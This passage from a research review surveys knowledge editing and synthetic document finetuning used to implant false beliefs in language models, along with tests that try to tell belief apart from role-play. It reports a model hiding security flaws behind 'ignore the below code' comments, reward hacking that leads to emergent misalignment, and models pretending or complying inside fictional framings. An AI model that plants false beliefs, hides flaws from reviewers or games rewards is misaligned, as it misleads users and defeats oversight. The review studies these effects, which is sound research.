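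A mistake early in such a chain makes the later steps wrong too. In one example, the model is asked which country the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* comes from, and it begins with Mozart. The system retrieves an edit about *The Little Prince*, wrongly treats it as a contradiction, continues with Saint-Exupéry and answers "France". The system therefore explores several chains at once and keeps the most promising.

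On MQuAKE's false edits, it answered 53.1% of questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 60.8% with GPT-4o. On a reworded set with longer contexts, the Llama figure fell to 27.9%. The new facts reach the model as text, so, as with other prompted corrections, it is unclear whether the model believes them.

In the same comparison, ROME scored 4.0% and fine-tuning 3.6%. Shi's fine-tuned models scored 67 to 71% on MQuAKE's two-step questions, probably mainly because Shi gave each case its own small set of added weights. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores to instability from making many edits to one model.

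Two other papers extend the tests. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) includes questions that need two or three new facts together. Its method trains a model on multi-step questions the model itself wrote, and reached 34 to 38% on Shi's bridge questions. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits the changed facts along a chain together and reports a relative gain of 9.4% over the best earlier method on 200 multi-hop cases. But its score only compares two probabilities, as CounterFact's efficacy score does.

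### Consequences from logical rules

Writing these tests by hand is slow, and Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to automate it. They collected facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and ran a program that looks for regularities in them. One of their rules reads:

spouse(X, Y) and citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z)

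If an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson an Australian citizen, then under the rule her husband is now Australian too. A language model then turns such rules and facts into questions. The researchers edited GPT-2 models with ROME, with a restricted form of fine-tuning, and with Knowledge Neurons, which adjusts individual neurons associated with a fact. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one. The questions come from MLaKE, a dataset built from Wikipedia.

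| Editor and model | Edited facts | Related facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 Medium | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| ROME, GPT-2 Large | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large | 24.6 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 |

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues stress the 24-point gap for fine-tuning and conclude that editors insert facts without their consequences. But even the edited facts score badly, so there was often no successful edit whose consequences could spread. The rules also have exceptions. Married people often share a nationality, but a model that changes a wife's nationality to Australian and leaves her husband's unchanged is not making an error.

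Knowledge Neurons hardly inserted the facts at all, yet the edited model did much better on the related questions. Many of these questions may not depend on the edit, which is a more likely explanation than the one Moteu Ngoli and colleagues give, that the method generalizes well. For example, their published samples include "What is Carl Sagan's occupation?", with the answer "author" taken from DBpedia. Scores for unedited models would have settled the matter, but the paper doesn't report any. Rule mining could still be an easy way to suggest consequences, as long as someone checks that each one follows and that the edit changes the answer.

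### A thousand edits in one model

A developer who corrects a deployed model will rarely correct only one fact. After their single-edit tests, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to the same model, using questions that all three of their models had originally got wrong. They then let each model answer freely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
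|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 53.1 | 45.4 | 22.9 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GRACE | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| WISE | 19.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Yang and colleagues write that every method except fine-tuning was nearly unusable, with an average of 9.3%, but that figure includes fine-tuning. Without it, the average in the table is about 3%.

Fine-tuning did better, but the fine-tuned models kept only 7%, 20% and 0.4% of their correct answers to unrelated questions. Models edited with GRACE kept all of theirs but learned almost nothing. Those edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND lost nearly all their old and new knowledge. When a model has lost that much, a wrong answer isn't evidence that it retains the original one.

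The order and grouping of edits also matter. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, and fine-tuning did best when it made them one at a time, but neither got above 30% on Llama-3-8b. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high and fell sharply as more batches were added, and later batches had lower success from the start. The facts weren't particularly related, so edits can evidently interfere with one another even when they don't conflict.

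Edit-then-Consolidate, described above, far exceeded these figures on questions from the same dataset after as many edits. AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues did not test, also did far better in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

### Judging documents after editing

A heavily edited model that still answers well may have lost something the usual tests don't measure. Anand also tested how the Qwen models with 1,000 edits, described above, weighed documents against their memory. The test used 174 facts that the unedited model had known confidently and whose subjects appeared in none of the edits. For each fact, one passage agreed with the model's memory and three contradicted it: one reported a genuine update, one made a plain false claim, and one backed the claim with unsupported authority.

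For a question q and a passage c, Anand measured

M = log P(alternative answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

A positive M means that the model leans towards the alternative, and the size of M shows how strongly it leans in either direction. A system that answers only when the lean is strong should make fewer mistakes. Anand ranked the cases by the size of M and calculated the error rate for the top few, then for more and more of them. The area under the resulting curve is called AURC, and a higher value means that the strength of a preference is a poorer guide to whether it is correct.

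To test whether any change to the weights could do this, Anand added random noise of the same overall size as the edits to the same layers, and also tried noise at five levels of severity. The table gives percent accuracy on the MMLU exam.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 0 |
| Noise matched in size to the edits | 62.5 | 0.005 |
| Cautious fine-tuning | 62.8 | 0.107 |
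| MEMIT | 60.5 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive fine-tuning | 61.0 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5 | 0.164 |
| Most severe noise | 37.3 | 0.088 |

Cautious fine-tuning left the exam score unchanged but harmed the model's judgment of documents about twenty times as much as matched noise did. On the quarter of decisions where the model's preference was strongest, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. AlphaEdit's figure means little because that model scored close to chance on the exam.

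Of the two milder methods, cautious fine-tuning mostly made the model rely more on its memory, while MEMIT made it rely more on passages. AURC rose by about the same amount after both, so the edited models had become worse at distinguishing when to rely on a passage, rather than simply relying on passages too much or too little.

Cautious fine-tuning left the exam score unchanged but still damaged the model, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 9.8 to 29.0. The most severe random noise raised perplexity almost as much, to 26.0, and wrecked the exam score, yet it did somewhat less harm to the weighing of documents. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for that harm in the fine-tuned model, though random noise may not closely resemble the damage that training does.

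In another control, Anand trained each edit towards the answer for a different fact. After 100 edits, this had narrowed the range of M as much as aggressive fine-tuning with the intended answers, so the content of those corrections seems not to matter. After 1,000 edits, the control was uninformative because the mismatched answers had ruined the model. The harm may come from long runs of small updates in general, whether or not they teach anything coherent.

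The effect also appeared in a second model, Mistral-7B. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because the rise in AURC after cautious fine-tuning ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits.

### Correcting a correction

Some facts need correcting more than once. Gu and colleagues tested repeated edits in three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 facts in each. In the asteroid example, the first round replaced the original answer, Aubert, with the true one, Hind. The second replaced Hind with a false answer, Harding, and the third restored Hind. After each round, the model had to choose between its original answer and the latest target. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it chose the target after editing with AlphaEdit, with and without a passage in the prompt.

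| Passage in the prompt | After round 1 (Hind) | After round 2 (Harding) | After round 3 (Hind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| For the original answer | 5.9 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| For the target | 93.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |
| Irrelevant | 69.4 | 28.0 | 64.6 |
| For a third answer | 53.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 |

Without a passage, the model chose Hind-type answers 79.4% of the time after round 1 but only 56.8% after round 3, even though it had received the same correction again. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave a lasting residue that makes the model's memory harder to restore.

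The drop in round 2 is weak support for this, because the target was different. True answers may be easier to install than false ones, and the unedited model already chose the true answer 33.7% of the time. Gu and colleagues don't report how often it chose the false one. The fair comparison is between rounds 1 and 3, where the result depends heavily on the prompt. With an irrelevant passage, the rate at which the model chose the target fell only from 69.4% to 64.6%. With a passage supporting the original answer, the target or a third answer, the model chose the target more often after round 3 than after round 1. A general weakening of the correction should have lowered the rate in those conditions too.

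The results for the other two editors are inconclusive. RLEdit's figures without a passage were 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8%, and UltraEdit's were 37.3%, 8.0% and 34.2%. UltraEdit's figure returned almost to its starting level, but that level was less than four points above the unedited model's, so there was only a small gain to lose.

General damage could explain the fall without any residue. By the end of round 3, the model had gone through 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and Gu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks declined as edits accumulated. Yang and colleagues' experiment with MEMIT shows that later edits can be less successful even when they contradict nothing. Anand's results suggest that such damage can be erratic, since the same 1,000 AlphaEdit edits left Qwen with an MMLU score of 27.5, 24.5 or 51.8%, depending on their order. Gu and colleagues' model still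 picked the target 96% of the time when a passage supported it, so the damage can't have been total. But it could still have affected recall, which the test without a passage depends on.

Damage is therefore the simpler explanation for now, though a residue may add to it. To separate the two effects, researchers could repeat the experiment with 1,000 unrelated facts in round 2 and reinstall the original corrections in round 3. The number of edits would explain the fall if the model then chose Hind about 57% of the time, whereas a rate near 80% would mean that the conflict explained it. They could also look for the residue directly by offering Harding as an option after round 3. The published test offered only Aubert and Hind, so it could not show whether the false answer from round 2 remained.

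## Training on documents that state the correction

Editors such as ROME and AlphaEdit insert one short sentence and leave the surrounding facts unchanged. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model on thousands of texts that treat the new fact as common knowledge. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) presented SDF as a general way to change what a model believes. Safety researchers had already used similar documents to give models hidden quirks, which auditors then tried to find. One false fact that Wang and colleagues chose, and later work kept, is that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

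### From a description to a trained model

The method expands a single description into a large set of texts:

1. *Description.* The researchers prepare several paragraphs, called a "universe context", about a world in which the fact holds. For the claim that traders unconsciously favor prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence, the description supplies a discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that profits from the effect.
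2. *Key facts.* A language model condenses the description into short claims.
3. *Document types.* For each claim, the language model lists kinds of text that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles.
4. *Document ideas.* It plans particular texts of each type.
5. *Drafts.* It writes one or more documents from each plan.
6. *Revision.* It criticizes each draft and rewrites it to fit the description, removing slips such as an unfilled "[Name Here]".
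7. *Mixing.* The researchers add ordinary web pages to the set.
8. *Finetuning.* They train the model on the mixture.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea is used to generate between one and ten documents. For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, plus 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model they mostly used.

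The training objective is the same as in pretraining. For a document with tokens x₁ … xₙ, training minimizes

L = − Σⱼ log P(xⱼ | tag, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

The tag is a fixed label that Slocum and colleagues put in front of every synthetic document. The model reads the tag, but the training loss excludes it, so the model never learns to produce it. The model learns that texts about the implanted fact follow the tag, which makes the model less likely to bring up the fact when the tag is absent.

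Without the tag and the web pages, the new fact appears in responses where it isn't relevant. One model had learned a false account of how regulators approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that an observer can identify the subject. With both precautions, Slocum and colleagues' models could rarely name the false fact when asked directly what they had been trained on. But they often revealed it when asked about their "surprising beliefs", probably because the synthetic documents describe things as surprising or unexpected far more often than ordinary web text does.

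### Why varied documents work better than repetition

Wang and colleagues initially reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief, but they added a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model writing the drafts had never seen the description, so some drafts contradicted it, and revision had mostly been repairing those contradictions. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. The bug's effect is evidence that documents need to agree with one another. Slocum and colleagues tested this deliberately by having Claude improve a poor set of documents one quality at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the description, or having them state it more directly, strengthened belief considerably, while making them more realistic did much less.

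Another experiment tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the description. The paraphrases worked about as well as the most varied set on direct questions about the fact, but the varied set did much better on questions that required the model to apply the fact elsewhere. This agrees with an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that paraphrases did about as well as full documents, because they had asked the model directly which of two accounts was true.

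A plausible explanation is that a model can learn to continue paraphrases by memorizing a single account, but a recipe, an oven manual and a kitchen safety notice that all assume 450°F are easier to predict if the model connects the temperature with what it already knows about ovens. Editing methods that install a single sentence don't encourage this connection, which may be why their corrections carry over so poorly to related questions.

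The apparent credibility of the documents had little effect. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in them with famous or invented ones, or removed them, and belief stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

They then labeled every document as a synthetic text meant to make language models believe something false. Belief in the most absurd claims fell, but belief in the more plausible ones hardly changed, even when the label specified which parts were untrue. The models recognized such documents as false when asked about them. Hase and colleagues complained that edits give a model no grounds for accepting them. Here the model had good grounds for rejecting the text and learned from it anyway, so this kind of training poorly imitates rational belief revision. The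 result could still be a genuine override, because that depends on how the model treats the fact afterwards, not on how it learned it. Training models on chats in which they had been told to pretend did prevent the belief from forming (pretence is discussed further under role-play below).

Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. Repeating a small set of documents many times worked for plausible facts but not for difficult ones. For one difficult fact, a false claim about how people review computer code, belief was 80% after training on 40,000 documents but 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000.

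### Applying the fact to other tasks

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with the two other correction methods, using Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts grouped into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of recent events |
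| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The facts in the first class aren't strictly corrections, because the model has no original answer for them to replace. The unmodified model even tended to favor the false versions, because the true events were often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The other three classes are therefore better evidence about overriding what a model has learned.

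For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence edits. They then gave the models three kinds of problem that don't ask for the fact. The cake example shows the differences:

- *Downstream tasks* ask the model to make something for which the fact matters, such as code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe.
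- *Causal implications* ask about a direct consequence, such as safety rules for the heat in a commercial bakery.
- *Fermi estimates* ask for a rough calculation several steps away. In the example in Slocum and colleagues' summary, the model estimates a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at the temperature in use.

Claude judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. This can make an edit look more effective than it is, because a model that gave one response fitting the false fact and nine ambiguous ones would score 100%.

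Prompting and SDF both did well on all three tests, except that neither did well on the downstream tasks for egregious facts. The model trained on documents about baking budgeted for ovens running at 450°F. A model trained on the Fibonacci claim recommended psychology and neuroscience courses for finance students and cited the invented research as the reason. The prompted model gave nearly the same advice. The model edited with AlphaEdit discussed the choice in general terms and never mentioned the claim.

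AlphaEdit failed partly because it links a subject to a short new answer, while these descriptions are full of long, interdependent claims. The statement "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing context blurs the internal representation that the editor has to change. The researchers tried many more rewordings of each claim, but this didn't consistently improve the results. This is strong evidence that AlphaEdit can't install a complicated story. Shi's experiments are a fairer guide for a single fact, such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. In those experiments, when the question named the subject, AlphaEdit's corrections supported further reasoning about as well as ordinary facts did.

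Two smaller tests support the view that SDF creates more than a reflex. Belief was the same when the researchers asked questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English. It also persisted when the questions contained up to ten distracting clauses.

### Warnings, critique and debate

Prompting and SDF gave different results once the researchers challenged the models. In the first challenge, they told the model in a system prompt that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the false fact, while prompted models often abandoned it. One false fact was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution, when they had actually rejected it. Despite the warning, the document-trained model answered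 that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

Slocum and colleagues take the prompted model's backing down as a sign that its underlying belief never changed. But the comparison is uneven, because the prompted model has the suspicious text in front of it and can set it aside, as Claude did in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. The document-trained model has no such text and can rarely identify which of its beliefs came from the finetuning, which may partly explain why it holds to them. A model usually can't trace its ordinary knowledge to a source either, though, so by the standard of genuine override, the test still counts in favor of SDF.

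In the second challenge, the model had to find the falsehoods in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. Document-trained models mostly missed them, except when the fact was egregious. Asked what was wrong with an account of the Kansas amendment passing, one model raised a minor point about whether a resulting abortion ban was still blocked. Models were somewhat better at finding the error when told a different model had written the text.

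For the third, Claude spent four turns arguing against the false fact and pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave in, while document-trained models usually held their position, and some tried to persuade Claude with details from the invented description. When the researchers confronted these models with known facts incompatible with the belief, they tended to reply that the matter required "a nuanced understanding" and to accept both the facts and the belief.

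Good evidence could still change these models' answers. When a simulated web search returned the full true description, the model's belief in the false fact dropped substantially. The unmodified model, given a search result that supported the false fact, moved about as far in the other direction for most classes of fact. Implanted facts and ordinary ones were therefore about equally vulnerable to an authoritative document. This is still a problem for a developer who wants the correction to last, because a deployed agent with web access may well come across the truth.

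Longer reasoning did little to weaken belief in implanted facts. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and told it to look critically for contradictions. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, for example by requesting up to 30 steps or enforcing an exact number of tokens. None consistently weakened belief. In one case, Qwen wrote that baking at 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

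This result only covers reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, because Qwen repeated itself beyond that. Today's leading models can reason productively for far longer. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training for reasoning may not have taught models to question firmly held beliefs, in which case better-trained models might be less likely to keep false ones. Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

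### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

The plausibility of a fact mattered more than almost anything else. In the hardest direct test, the model read a true and a false description and reasoned about which was right. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, finetuned models chose the false description less often as the facts became less plausible. For egregious facts, Slocum and colleagues found that neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief.

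The gravity example shows that such a belief can hold in one task and fail in another. After finetuning, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the correct law when it was given both descriptions. Llama also chose the correct law when asked to critique a text. A physics problem only requires the model to select a formula, and the documents supplied one. Comparing or criticizing accounts also draws on everything else the model has learned about gravity, and pretraining contained far more text on that subject than the few million tokens used in finetuning.

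A model can even act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues implanted the false claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When told to hide security flaws in its programs, the model sometimes added the comment, as though to keep reviewers away, but it almost never judged the claim true when it compared the false description with the true one. Adding a useless comment has no downside for the model, so the behavior is weak evidence of belief, and stating the claim in the prompt worked as well. The experiment shows why a test of whether a model uses a fact should be paired with one in which the model considers whether the fact is true.

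Researchers can partly predict which facts will take hold. Slocum and colleagues gave the unmodified model questions with a true and a false option and measured how much probability it gave the false one. Across the 24 facts, that probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures of belief. The model's own 1-to-10 ratings of plausibility were less predictive. SDF thus works best when the new fact conflicts least with what the model already believes. The probe experiments, covered in the discussion of role-play, show the same trend inside the network.

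### One model for many corrections

SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked slot in its prompt. Each training document followed a prompt that stated that document's fact. The researchers trained the main version on 1,025 facts and tested it on others. They compared it with 25 models based on Qwen3-8B, each trained to believe one fact using 10,000 documents.

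Their scoring is stricter than that of Slocum and colleagues. A response counts as belief only if it follows the fact and neither the answer nor the reasoning cites the prompt as the source. Under this rule, the ordinary Qwen model with a fact in its prompt scored close to zero because it nearly always cited the prompt when it used the fact. This explains how prompting could match SDF on the earlier tests of use without producing the same state. However, a model that cites the prompt may still believe the fact.

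On simple questions about unseen facts, the score rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the new model came close to the models trained on a single fact, except for events after its training data ended. It tended to cite the prompt for those events because it had no information about them from training. It also cited the prompt much more often on practical tasks such as debugging code.

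The new model was also easier to talk out of its beliefs than the models trained on a single fact. More of those models held out when a user asked whether they were sure and then claimed to have checked authoritative references. The new model also still had difficulty with egregious facts. Further training that penalized any mention of the prompt improved most scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have taught the model to hide the source rather than believe the fact. The same worry about training on something close to the test applies to the second stage of Edit-then-Consolidate.

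The study also found a side effect of ordinary SDF. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional and calculated

separation = average P("real") for real things − average P("real") for fictional things

A value of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and new ones, such as a substance called orrenite. Models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. Scores on three general benchmarks were unaffected.

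Some apparent belief in an implanted fact may therefore be general credulity. But when the researchers decoded the activations of models trained on a single fact, they still found words such as "false" and "wrong" in response to other false claims, but not to the implanted one. This suggests that the damage affects judgments about whether unfamiliar things exist more than judgments about claims in general. Future tests of document-trained models should still include false facts that the documents never mentioned.

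### What later training does to the belief

Facts inserted by ROME were fragile when the model was trained further on other text. SDF did better in a similar test, in which Wang and colleagues trained their models further on worked mathematics problems and found no loss of belief. That training was unrelated to the implanted facts, though, so it leaves open the harder question of whether a model will interpret new lessons in light of what the documents taught it.

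*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappears if a prompt during training tells the model that hacking is acceptable in this case, presumably because the model then doesn't learn that it is the kind of system that cheats. If so, a model that already believed hacking was acceptable might avoid this misalignment without the prompt.

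They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. By the usual measures, the model adopted this belief. It expressed the belief in direct answers, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a program could pass by exiting before the tests ran.

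Training on the documents did not protect the models from misalignment. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. Models that learned to hack without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs, while those first trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Models given the protective prompt instead scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

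In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Neither these documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone, but a model given both became considerably more likely to justify its moral choices by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association that affects later training, but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad behavior. They also cite a study in which training on documents led a model to associate a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values.

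If this holds generally, it is a serious problem for SDF as a method of correction, because a correction always has something to override. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. The first set of documents raised one measure of misalignment even before the reinforcement learning, so they may have strengthened the link they were supposed to break. The model also sees a prompt during every training example, whereas an implanted belief might play no part while the model is writing code. And whether hacking is acceptable is a value judgment, not a factual question like the temperature of an oven.

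Other work also suggests that documents change a model's attitudes less thoroughly than its factual beliefs. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers used SDF to teach models about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed how favorably the models answered direct questions about these subjects, but not how they answered loosely related questions or carried out practical tasks. This need not conflict with the baking results, because a cook who accepts 450°F has to set the oven differently, while someone can accept a report about factory farming and still recommend the same recipes.

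The reward-hacking experiment also lacks the most important comparison for judging genuine override, a model that learned the same view in pretraining. Such a model might be protected, or it might become just as misaligned after learning to hack. If it became just as misaligned, researchers would learn little from the experiment about how deeply documents implant beliefs. The comparison would be easier with facts. Researchers could take a fact that some models learned in pretraining, implant it in models that don't know it, train both groups further on material whose lesson depends on that fact, and see whether they draw the same conclusions.

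## Telling belief from role-play

A model that consistently pretended to believe a new fact could pass tests of whether it acts as though the fact were true. In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* (2025), an Alignment Forum post that partially replicates the first SDF experiments, Lucassen told a model to pretend and gave it the same tests. The model scored 100% on all four.

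### A perfect score without belief

The four tests came from Wang and colleagues:

- The model answers multiple-choice questions about the fact.
- It chooses between the true answer and the false one.
- It answers an open question, which another model grades.
- It reads the true and the false version and reasons about which is right.

Lucassen trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling. The trained model scored about 48% to 78%, depending on the test, close to what Wang and colleagues had found for similarly implausible facts.

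Among the comparison prompts, stating the claim in the system prompt worked poorly on everything except the multiple-choice questions. Lucassen then added ten examples of answers that went along with other false claims. Examples using common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space, mainly improved results on the open questions. With absurd claims, such as that the Pacific is smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model beat the trained one on all four tests. Perhaps the absurd examples worked as an instruction to pretend. Lucassen therefore gave that instruction directly, which produced the perfect score.

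This is a false positive, because the tests indicate full belief when the model has no reason to believe that honey spoils. Its weights are unchanged, and an instruction to pretend isn't evidence. A high score can therefore come from either belief or pretence. This doesn't show that document-trained models are pretending, since nobody told them to, and Lucassen accepts that the problem matters less for beliefs that nobody has tried to implant. It matters more when researchers use the scores to improve a method of implanting beliefs, because a change that made the model better at playing along would look like progress.

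Slocum and colleagues ran a similar control and got a different result. Their pretending model did well on the open questions and the two-option choice, but poorly when also told to scrutinize its own reasoning. Document-trained models mostly keep to the false fact under such an instruction, so Slocum and colleagues concluded that those models are not simply pretending. But Lucassen's pretending model still scored 100% or close to it under similar challenges. In one, the prompt included a warning that the model had been finetuned on something false, and in another it included the true fact.

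The wording of the prompts may explain the disagreement. A model told both to pretend and to examine its beliefs has to prioritize one instruction. Elsewhere, Slocum and colleagues used a warning that told the model to answer "according to what you actually believe". Such a request exposes pretence only if the model treats it as an instruction to stop pretending, and some models may treat it as part of the role-play. Lucassen also found, in an informal check, that the instruction to pretend worked in Spanish, so the persistence of SDF beliefs across languages doesn't rule out pretence either.

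### Harm as a test of belief

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why behavior alone tells us little about what a language model believes. An observer who knows what an agent wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes. This works fairly well for animals, whose drives are mostly known, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

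Lucassen's remedy was to use harm avoidance, a goal that developers deliberately train into chat models. A model that is only pretending should drop the role if staying in it would get someone hurt, just as the actor playing a flat-earther would drop his if he had a flight to catch.

For this test, Lucassen trained Llama on documents presenting bleach as a sports drink, then gave it questions from users who clearly planned to drink undiluted bleach. The danger had to be explicit, because ordinary Llama would play along if the bleach was diluted or the plan was vague. Lucassen expected the document-trained model to endorse the plan and the other models to object, but the test did not separate them this way.

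A commenter who had evidently worked on the earlier SDF experiments suspected that the model had never learned the fact properly, because it scored very low on the open questions and on the comparison of the two versions. Lucassen had used Qwen to help generate the documents after Claude proved unhelpful, and some of them may have contradicted the claim. The bug in Wang and colleagues' pipeline showed that such contradictions weaken belief considerably. If this is what happened, the experiment had no model that believed the claim to compare with the one pretending to, so it provides little evidence about whether harm can distinguish belief from pretence.

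The commenter suggested teaching a model a false claim that is harmless by itself, such as that uranium is lighter than air, and then asking whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. The training documents would be easier to generate, and the question would not contain an obvious danger word like "bleach". Some models refuse requests after recognizing a surface cue, without reasoning about the consequences, so a model that believed bleach was a good drink might still refuse a request that mentioned it.

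The test can also fail in the other direction. Lucassen gave R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, a scenario from earlier safety research in which it had a motive to comply with harmful requests. R1 complied even after Lucassen labeled the scenario as fiction, and its reasoning mentioned the fictional setting. So for some models, a harmful answer may be role-play.

### Leaving the role

A gentler check is to tell the model that the role-play is over. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* tried this on Gemini with scenarios from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, including descriptions of its own posture. When the researchers followed MASK scenarios with "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked the model about itself,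 it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

Telling Gemini in the system prompt that it was Qwen had a more lasting effect. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only when faced with convincing evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the plain statement probably changed what the model believed about itself. If Gemini had just been following its system prompt closely, the instruction to pretend should have worked as well.

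Slocum and colleagues found that training a model on chats in which it had been told to pretend did not make it believe the false facts. Each chat began with a system prompt that called the facts false and required the model to act as though they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model gave the true answers. Putting a similar instruction in front of documents weakened belief but did not completely prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats changed how the model plays roles but not how it ordinarily answers.

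Ordinary SDF evidently does something different, since the false fact persists without any such prompt. But the chats always paired the pretence with a cue, so the pretence would be expected to end when the cue disappeared. A model could in principle learn a role that needs no cue and that no prompt can end. No conversation would distinguish that role from belief, and on Dennett's view the two would not differ. Anyone who thinks they would differ needs evidence from inside the network.

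### Truth probes

A truth probe takes the model's hidden state h after a statement and calculates

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training chooses the direction w and the offset b so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on layer 35 of the edited Llama 70B, using 200 statements that put something in the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company. The probes also worked on other sets of simple statements.

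The researchers then applied the probes to questions about the implanted facts, once with the original answer and once with the target answer. An item counted as implanted belief only if the probe classified the target as true and the original as false. For Danielle Darrieux, the probe had to classify "English" as true and "French" as false. Most facts implanted by prompting or SDF passed, except for egregiously false ones such as the inverse cube law of gravity.

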